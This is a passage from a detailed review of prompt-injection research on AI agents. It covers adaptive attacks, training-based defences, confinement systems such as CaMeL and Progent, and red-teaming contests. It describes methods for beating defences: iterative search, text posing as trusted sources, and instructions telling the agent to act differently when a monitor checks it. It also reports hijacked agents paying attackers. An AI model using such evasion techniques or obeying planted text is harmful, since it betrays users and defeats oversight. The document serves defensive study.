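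In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeats four steps: propose candidate texts, try them on the defended system and score the results, select the most promising candidates, and update the method for proposing new ones. The score has to show partial progress, because if every failure counts as zero, the attacker can't tell which candidates are closer to working. In the automated search, a second model therefore graded each attempt from 1 to 10.

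Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient methods** use the model's parameters to calculate which changes of wording make the desired output more likely. The researchers found these unreliable for text and used them against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
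- **Search** asks a language model, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite earlier attempts in light of their scores, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

Static attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while the search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. These figures depend heavily on which model the defence protects. The table shows results for two models on 80 AgentDojo scenarios (slightly fewer for the Protect AI classifier). The static attack uses one standard wording, and the adaptive attack is the search.

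| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
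| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Testing a new defence on that model with that attack would therefore have shown an attack success rate of zero even if the defence did nothing. Adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini had success rates of 47 to 81 percent with a defence in place, lower than the headline figures suggest. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates but did not test this.

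Defenses that rely on training did no better. MetaSecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, and the search raised that rate to 96 percent. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case against StruQ, usually with text that imitated messages from a higher-ranking source, which the model had learned to trust.

PIGuard was the most resistant classifier, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 39 percent with PIGuard. PIGuard may therefore appear more secure partly because the agent does less. The researchers still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

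The MELON result shows how an attacker can use knowledge of a defence. Without a description of MELON, the search still beat it in 76 percent of scenarios on one open model, because some texts happened to work only in the run with the user's real request. When the researchers added a full description of MELON, the search soon found texts with instructions for the agent to behave differently if it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

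### What the human attackers added

The contest covered five of the defences and had 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence in common with the automated search. At least one person succeeded in all 29 cases, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. This comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent.

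Most attempts by human contestants failed. Less than 1 percent succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, and the share rounded to 0.0 percent against GPT-5 with the Protect AI classifier. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants still beat every challenge.

In some challenges, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate was 28.8 percent without Spotlighting and 43.7 percent with it. Different people may have attempted the two versions, so the higher rate does not show that Spotlighting weakened the model, but there is no sign here that it helped.

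### How realistic the attackers were

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The search also had access to the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real product might hide. A defence that fails under these conditions could still deter someone with less time or information.

In the scenarios where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON. The number of attempts matters if the operator is monitoring for attacks. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

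Attackers can avoid this kind of monitoring by practising elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red refined its messages in the simulation, then got the real agent to cut prices and cancel a customer's order by falsely claiming to be an administrator. For a widely sold assistant, an attacker could buy a subscription and practise on their own account.

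### Why tuning against known attacks fails

An instruction can be phrased in an unlimited number of ways, and a defence built from examples covers only some of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a shared weakness in defences based on prompts, training, classifiers and hidden tests. Each checks whether outside text looks or behaves like an injection, but the attacker writes that text and can change its appearance while keeping the same goal. For example, a classifier trained on commands may miss a passage that describes the unwanted action as something colleagues have already agreed to.

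Training a model on attacks from an adaptive attacker can also fail to protect it, as He and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used RL-Hammer, an existing method that trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and added its successful attacks to the training data. These attacks were mostly variations on two templates, because the attacker gained no extra reward for finding another approach once one worked. After training, the defended model resisted these templates better, but the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

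Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers on image classifiers had the same problem years earlier, when training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Only methods that searched for new attacks throughout training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of alteration included in the search. Researchers can define these kinds precisely for images, for example as all changes below a certain size to each pixel, but nobody has a comparable definition that covers every misleading sentence.

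### RETA and the strength of its attackers

He and colleagues designed a defence called RETA to address both weaknesses. Before each action, the model has to reason about whether the action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. To widen the range of attacks used in training, the researchers rewarded their attacking model for succeeding and for using strategies unlike those it had already found.

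To measure this resemblance, another model summarises the strategy behind each attack, and software compares the summary with a regularly updated dictionary of 32 basic strategies. A judge model then scores how well the dictionary explains the new attack, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (completely). If the score is s, the attacker's reward for novelty is

r = 1 − (s − 1)/4

so a completely familiar strategy earns nothing and a completely new one earns 1. The defended model then trains on the successful attacks. It earns separate rewards for not doing what the attacker wants, for completing the user's task and for sound reasoning.

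The researchers tested RETA on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with six adaptive attacks. No attack succeeded more than 7.5 percent of the time. The average success rate was 2.9 percent for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Llama, compared with 32.1 and 14.2 percent without a defence. Under the search attack, the hardest for RETA, a version of Qwen trained only on static attacks failed in 50 percent of cases. Training on the varied attacks reduced this to 17.5 percent, and adding the reasoning and combined rewards reduced it to 7.5 percent. Both parts of the design therefore seem to help.

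However, RETA's attackers were much weaker than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used the same kind of search, but with at most 200 attempts per case instead of 800, and with a version of Qwen3-4B proposing the attacks instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. No humans took part. The search succeeded in only 57.5 percent of cases against undefended Qwen, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which a simple static attack already worked. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in every scenario against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model.

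Results for older defences also suggest that the attackers in He and colleagues' search were weak. MetaSecAlign failed 96 percent of the time in the 2025 study, but only 25 percent of the time on Qwen and 20 percent on Llama in He and colleagues' search. The two teams protected different models, which may explain part of the difference. Still, if the search understated MetaSecAlign's failure rate, RETA's 7.5 percent may also be too low.

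The test was also small. Each attack covered 40 cases per model, so a success rate of 7.5 percent means three successes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate on cases of this kind runs from about 2 to 20 percent.

Some of the lowest numbers may only show that an attack failed to learn. *RAISED* (2026), another training defence, tested PISmith, one of the six attacks used on RETA, and found that it received no signal it could learn from. The paper therefore claims robustness only against static attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The same caution applies to RETA's two results of exactly zero, because those attackers also learn by reinforcement.

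He and colleagues found two recurring faults in RETA. Sometimes the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted but carried it out anyway. In other cases it rejected information it needed for the user's task. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen version of RETA completed 55.8 percent of users' tasks, compared with 69.2 percent for MetaSecAlign.

Checking actions against the user's request also has a limit that better training may not remove. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to handle requests for a report. When an outsider requests the report, sending it fits the user's instruction, although the user would have wanted to approve any sharing outside the company. The paper's defence learns such preferences from the user's corrections. Starting with no stored preferences, it let through 35.0 percent of the first five attacks and 6.1 percent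 of the first 80, so the user has to catch some early mistakes or bear their consequences.

### Attacks by teams of agents

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a test with much stronger automated attackers. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) replaced the single model that proposes attacks with 16 agents in eight teams. Each team starts with a different general strategy. The agents work in parallel, share notes and can see the best attempts so far. Together they get up to 320 attempts per scenario.

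The researchers created 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a random and usually harmless action. For example, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. Harmless goals test whether a model tends to ignore instructions in outside text, separately from whether it recognises danger. Other tests mix these abilities together, because a model might refuse to send passwords to a stranger only because it recognises the danger. Attacks would therefore probably succeed less often if their goals were openly malicious. Kurakin and colleagues argue that the results still matter for security, because an attacker could combine several innocent-looking steps into a harmful action.

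Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, withstood the strongest attacker in 66 percent of scenarios, compared with 1 to 10 percent for the other six. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's products.

The strength of the attacker made a large difference. Agents based on three smaller Gemini models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. Agents based on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within the same limit, and in 34 within the full budget. A developer who tested with only the smaller attackers would have recorded perfect resistance. The attacking models that He and colleagues name in their tests of RETA were smaller still.

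Kurakin and colleagues found that the strongest attacker was better at making the unwanted action look necessary for the user's task, and at wording its text to avoid suspicion. Its agents also switched faster to promising approaches that others had found. Attackers did better when they could read the defending model's reasoning, which suggests that hiding this reasoning gives some protection.

Learning from earlier successes helped the attackers even more. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by the strongest attacker in 35 percent of scenarios when the attacking agents started without stored strategies and could not save new ones. When they could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, it did so in only 5 percent. Tests that treat each scenario separately may therefore underestimate an attacker who works against the same model for a long time.

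### Whether training can make injection rare enough

OpenAI's work on GPT-Red is the strongest case for training models to resist prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. The attacker earned rewards for successful injections, while the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their original task. As each side improved, the other had to train against a stronger opponent.

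In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks, the same problem that He and colleagues found with RL-Hammer. With many defenders, it had to look for the particular weaknesses of each. Later in training, it also found more complex attacks, such as text that the model mistook for its own reasoning.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In later tests using scenarios based on a human contest, GPT-Red's attacks on this model succeeded less than 4 percent of the time, and the rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. The tests left out the protections OpenAI adds around its models, which would probably reduce the rate further. Wallace and colleagues hope that stronger attackers and defenders will keep improving each other, but say that robustness "remains far from solved".

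The 4 percent figure is an average over attempts, while Kurakin and colleagues count a scenario as broken if any of up to 320 attempts succeeds. The two results therefore aren't directly comparable. An attacker who can keep trying would probably succeed in more than 4 percent of scenarios.

GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from the same attacker that tested it, so a different attacker might succeed more often. On attacks stronger than those used in training, and on types of task left out of training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent. It withstood all the recorded attacks from the human contest, but these were static and written against earlier models.

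David C doubts that any such method can solve the problem. He argues that marking data, training models to rank instructions and detecting attacks are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

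Training can still help, because a model can learn to treat two kinds of text differently even if nothing forces it to. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the other models suggests that some models have learned this much better than others. But a parameterised query works against every possible entry, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas experiments on a trained model cover only the attacks that someone tried. The results so far support David C on this point, since resistance that looked complete against weaker attackers repeatedly failed against stronger ones.

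The two sides disagree more about whether developers can keep injection rare than about whether it will remain possible. This depends partly on whether attackers or defenders benefit more as models improve. OpenAI expects better models to supply better attacks for training. Kurakin and colleagues found that more capable models were also stronger attackers, and that models good at exploiting software flaws tended to be good at prompt injection, although they compared only five attackers on this point. A developer can train against the strongest model available today, but may have to defend a product for years against models developed later.

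The risk also depends on what a successful attack can do. David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary program code. He cites the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. If the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests that the task may not be suitable for a language model.

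## Experiments on limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Confinement applies David C's advice by using ordinary code to limit what an agent can do, whatever its model outputs. For example, an email assistant that can only save drafts cannot send a bank statement to a stranger, however persuasive the planted text is.

This approach suits agents because every action passes through code that the developer controls, which can apply the same rule each time. Confinement adds a check on which actions an agent is authorised to take in a system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent in without establishing this.

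### Keeping three abilities apart

The simplest way to confine an agent is to decide in advance what it may be connected to. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out together. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three, but that removing any one of them prevents the theft.

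Sending data out is the hardest of the three to prevent, because any tool that can make a web request can do it. An attacker could make the agent load an image from a web address that contains a stolen password, and the attacker's server would record the address. Willison lists more than a dozen products with such flaws, and says the companies usually fixed them by blocking the way the data was sent out. But users who connect tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination themselves, and no single supplier can fix that.

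Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a similar rule with a broader third ability. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. The third ability therefore also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything.

Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. An agent's restrictions can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

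A developer can check compliance without testing the model, since the rule concerns only the agent's connections. But many useful assistants need all three abilities. Meta says these agents need supervision, such as human approval, but acknowledges that users may approve requests blindly and that approval works poorly for background tasks. The rule also does not stop planted text from making an agent give its user false information.

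### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, lets an agent have all three abilities but controls how data moves between them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. If an attacker wrote that email, it could give a false address for Bob and tell the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages as well.

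1. **Planning.** A first model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address. The planning model never reads the email, so the attacker cannot add a step that forwards other messages.
2. **Reading.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It passes the email to a second model that has no tools and must return an email address. The attacker can make this model return the wrong address, but it has no way to send anything.
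3. **Labelling.** The interpreter stores the address with labels for where it came from and who may read it, which *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, calls sources and readers. Anything the program computes from the address inherits its labels.
4. **Checking.** Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. It sends the message if the address is already on the user's list of trusted contacts. Otherwise it asks the user to approve it.

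The first two steps come from the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The DeepMind team pointed out that this design would have sent the reminder to the attacker, because the plan was correct and only the address was false. They added the labels and the policy check to prevent this.

### What CaMeL guarantees

The agent can make only the tool calls that its plan allows, whatever the untrusted text contains, and each call runs only if its inputs carry labels that the policy allows. Unlike the trained resistance in the previous section, this protection does not depend on how the attacker words the text or how often they try. It requires a genuine user request, correct labels and policy, and an interpreter with no exploitable bugs.

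A fixed plan gives less protection when the user's request is vague. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) turned off CaMeL's policy checks and asked it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file, so the attacker could choose the action. With the policy checks on, every attack in their tests failed.

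CaMeL does not check whether content is true. In the example, a policy that accepts any trusted contact would let the attacker redirect the reminder to the wrong colleague. An attacker could also write a false report that the second model summarises faithfully for the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their aims.

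Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison says this makes him nervous, because he still finds such rules hard to get right after two decades of work on application security. Asking the user about doubtful cases is another weakness, since people who see many requests may start approving all of them. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

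Garby and colleagues found flaws in how CaMeL passes labels from one piece of data to another. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, and a later step changes it to false unless the user's bank balance is high. If the balance is high, that step never runs. CaMeL adds a "secret" label only when a step runs, so the variable stays public even though it reveals that the balance is high. In another case, CaMeL treated untrusted data as trusted after it was inserted into a longer piece of text.

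Retries can also leak information, because the code that retries a failed plan is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether the policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Most of these flaws would be hard for an attacker to exploit, because the planning model writes the program without reading the attacker's text. But they show that CaMeL's guarantee rests on an argument about its design and has not been proven for its code.

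### The cost in completed tasks

Published results on CaMeL's usefulness differ widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite the developers' figures for OpenAI's o3 model, which completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two other models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Both completed 37.5 percent of the tasks with policy checks, compared with 67 and 71 percent without them. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on banking, chat and travel tasks. The models completed between 26 and 53 percent of the tasks with CaMeL, and between 63 and 90 percent with no defence.

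The three tests used different models and tasks, and the banking test had only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the 95 percent confidence interval around 37.5 percent is wide, from about 11 to 64 percent. Still, Garby and colleagues changed only the policy checks between their two sets of runs, so the checks probably account for much of the drop in performance.

In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to read the account number from that file. A policy that forbids payments to accounts found in untrusted files blocks an attacker who has altered the bill, but it also blocks payment of a genuine bill, because both account numbers are labeled untrusted. Requiring a person to approve the payment would stop the attack only if that person noticed the wrong account number.

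*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of CaMeL in systems with several agents, predicts that CaMeL will reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code. The AutoDojo results offer some support, since the newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 53 percent of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini. But better planning can't help an agent complete a task that the policy forbids.

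Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

Garby and colleagues tried to recover the lost tasks by allowing exceptions. Their agent, Randori, follows the same general design as CaMeL, but its plan can specify in advance that the agent may use a particular piece of untrusted data for a sensitive action. The agent first tests its plan in a simulated environment so it can correct errors before it reads any real outside text. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75 percent of the banking tasks.

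Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the exceptions blocked this attack but lowered task completion from 75 to 62.5 percent with one model and from 65 to 54 percent with another. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, so part of its advantage may come from having fewer rules.

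Some designs limit an agent's usefulness on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues whose designs restrict agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Such a restriction matters little to a company that needs an agent only to sort invoices, but much more to someone who wants a general assistant.

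### Systems that limit privileges

Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), controls which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, and ordinary code checks every call against them. If the user asks the agent to pay the rent, for example, the rules might allow a payment to the landlord and forbid changing the password. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires them to rewrite the agent. The researchers reported that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent.

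Progent does not track where data came from. It can also revise its rules during a task, using what the tools return, so the attacker's text can reach the model that writes the rules. Two other systems make different choices:

- **DRIFT** plans a sequence of tool calls from the user's request, then has a language model judge whether each departure from the plan is acceptable.
- **ROPE** tracks the origin of sensitive inputs, such as a payee's account number, and blocks the call if they came from untrusted content.

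### AutoDojo's comparison of ten defences

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test defences against an adaptive attacker who does not know which defence is running and sees only how often each planted text succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a new text in each of six rounds, in a search similar to the one Nasr and colleagues used. The same text has to work on agents carrying out different requests.

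The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, which was easy to attack without a defence. It covers 57 user tasks and 389 combinations of a task and an attack. "Tasks completed" is the share of tasks the agent finished when there was no attack.

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed | Static attack success | AutoDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
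| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | System | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | System | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | System | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

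AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text, even when an existing attack worked better. A real attacker could use whichever attack was more successful.

The four systems that restrict actions resisted attacks best. AutoDojo more than doubled attacks' success rate against DRIFT, which relies on a model's judgement during the task, but made little difference against CaMeL and ROPE. Across all five models, attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8 percent of the time, always in the travel tasks. Some of these may not be real failures of CaMeL, because Garby and colleagues report that AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when an agent merely quotes a hotel review word for word.

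Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more for the agent to decide. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17 percent of cases where the user specified everything, and in 54 percent where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the bill-payment task, AutoDojo added an ordinary-looking notice that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard found no instruction to remove, and the agent paid the attacker. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11 percent for every type of request. Only four of the 57 tasks left the action entirely open, so the figures for those tasks are rough.

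This attacker was weaker than the ones Nasr and colleagues used, because it had only six rounds and no information about the defence. For Progent and DRIFT, the researchers developed the attacks against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the final configuration might do better. Several of the researchers also helped to develop ROPE.

Progent reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo, but by far more on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Completion on AgentDyn fell from 47 to 7 percent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 37 to 2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, the two models completed 43 and 25 percent of tasks, respectively. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies, but they cite an earlier test in which it completed no tasks.

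### An adaptive attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe builds security tools of this kind, noticed that developers had tested action-level defences mostly against fixed attacks. Such testing had made earlier defences look strong until Nasr and colleagues broke them. In June 2026, Narisetty's team attacked Progent through its one exposed component, the model that revises the rules. They planted text describing the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the list of permitted actions.

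The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules, and was run three times. Without a defence, standard attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time. Progent reduced this to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. Progent's developers had found rates of about 0.5 to 4.2 percent in their adaptive tests with GPT-4o.

The lower rate for the adaptive attack suggests it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues think that making the text sound harmless to the model writing the rules also made the agent less likely to obey it. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, they used one handwritten template and did not improve it through repeated attempts. The averages also include a set of office tasks in which no attack worked even without Progent.

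The Progent experiments did not test an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit. For example, if an agent may send messages to a whole team, an attacker might get it to post confidential information there, and Progent would not block the message because it breaks no rule.

In this setting, the Progent defence reduced task completion under attack from 45 percent to 27 percent, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

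### A filter on the model's output

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, reported no failures for a much simpler check in application code. They put three secrets, including a login token, into the standing instructions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker tried to extract the secrets through the chat, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and reusing its best attempts.

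Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. These included security rules in the prompt, markers around the user's text and a ranking of instructions by priority. They lasted 49 to 277 rounds before a near-complete leak, often with little warning. An input screen that combined fixed patterns with a second model failed after 39 rounds. An output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

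The filter knew the exact secrets in advance and looked only for exact matches. Deep and colleagues counted leaks the same way, so the design almost guaranteed a score of zero. If the model had spelled out the token letter by letter or written it in code, the filter would have let it through and the researchers would not have counted it. They acknowledge this limitation. Some of their attacks also got the model to use a secret without stating it, or drew information from changes in its refusals.

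The chatbot had no tools, and the attacker typed directly to it, so the result does not show that an output filter can protect an agent that reads email, where nobody can list every private sentence in advance. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for the security-testing company Swept AI, also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts. A separate program can hold the login token and use it for the model, so the model cannot reveal it.

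### Verifying the code around the model

Confinement makes security depend on ordinary software rather than on the model, and that software can have bugs. A flaw in the interpreter or in the code that opens attachments could let an attacker bypass the policy check. Programmers can rule out specified kinds of bug with formal verification, in which they write a mathematical proof about a program and a computer checks every step.

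Formally verifying software used to take experts years of work, so few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Under those conditions, the programs finish normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A policy checker with a proof like this could still enforce a badly written policy.

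Garby and colleagues wrote Randori's interpreter in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved a property closer to what an agent needs, called noninterference. If a plan contains no exceptions, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probability of any trusted result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program the interpreter can run, including ones that a compromised model writes.

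No comparable proof exists for the language model itself, but the noninterference theorem holds whatever the model outputs. Developers still have to label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool, and they cannot use the proof to find any they have missed.

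## Prompt injection tests on released models

The experiments in the last two sections mostly compared defences on the same model and tasks. Tests of released models compare different models as supplied by their developers. They show how often an agent built on a particular model follows planted text, but they seldom show why. If one model follows planted text half as often as another, the cause could be its training, its size or an undisclosed filter.

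Public competitions pay volunteers for successful attacks. Government institutes run their own evaluations, and developers publish theirs in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Most of these tests connect the model to simulated tools, and many leave out the filters and approval steps used in the finished product.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public red-teaming contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4 percent) succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

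In one scenario, a shopping assistant knew that its user was 14 years old, and the participant had to get it to buy a gun. Participants could type to the agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read, such as a log file. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 percent. These rates count successes per user session, so they are higher than the share of attempts that succeeded. When the goal was a forbidden action, the gap was wider, with rates of 4.2 percent for direct attacks and 36.8 percent for indirect ones.

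The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100 percent after ten. Every attack had already worked at least once, so they were much stronger than a typical attempt.

### The 2026 indirect-injection competition

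Gray Swan's next large contest covered only indirect prompt injection and required participants to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a second model also judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack.

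The contest attracted 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 percent, succeeded. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8 percent of submitted attacks succeeded. This rate is four times as high because it excludes the attempts that participants abandoned.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. About 0.5 percent of 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, with 8.5 percent of attempts succeeding and at least one success in every scenario. Participants saw the models under random false names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people, so the differences probably reflect the models more than how hard people tried to attack them. However, ten of the 13 models tested ran without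 step-by-step reasoning, which many customers would use.

Participants knew more than most real attackers would, since they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, but this holds only for attackers no better than the contestants. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the arena. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human contestants.

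### Whether attacks carry over between models

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially if the first model was hard to attack. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on Opus, although they succeeded 25 to 64 percent of the time on the more vulnerable models.

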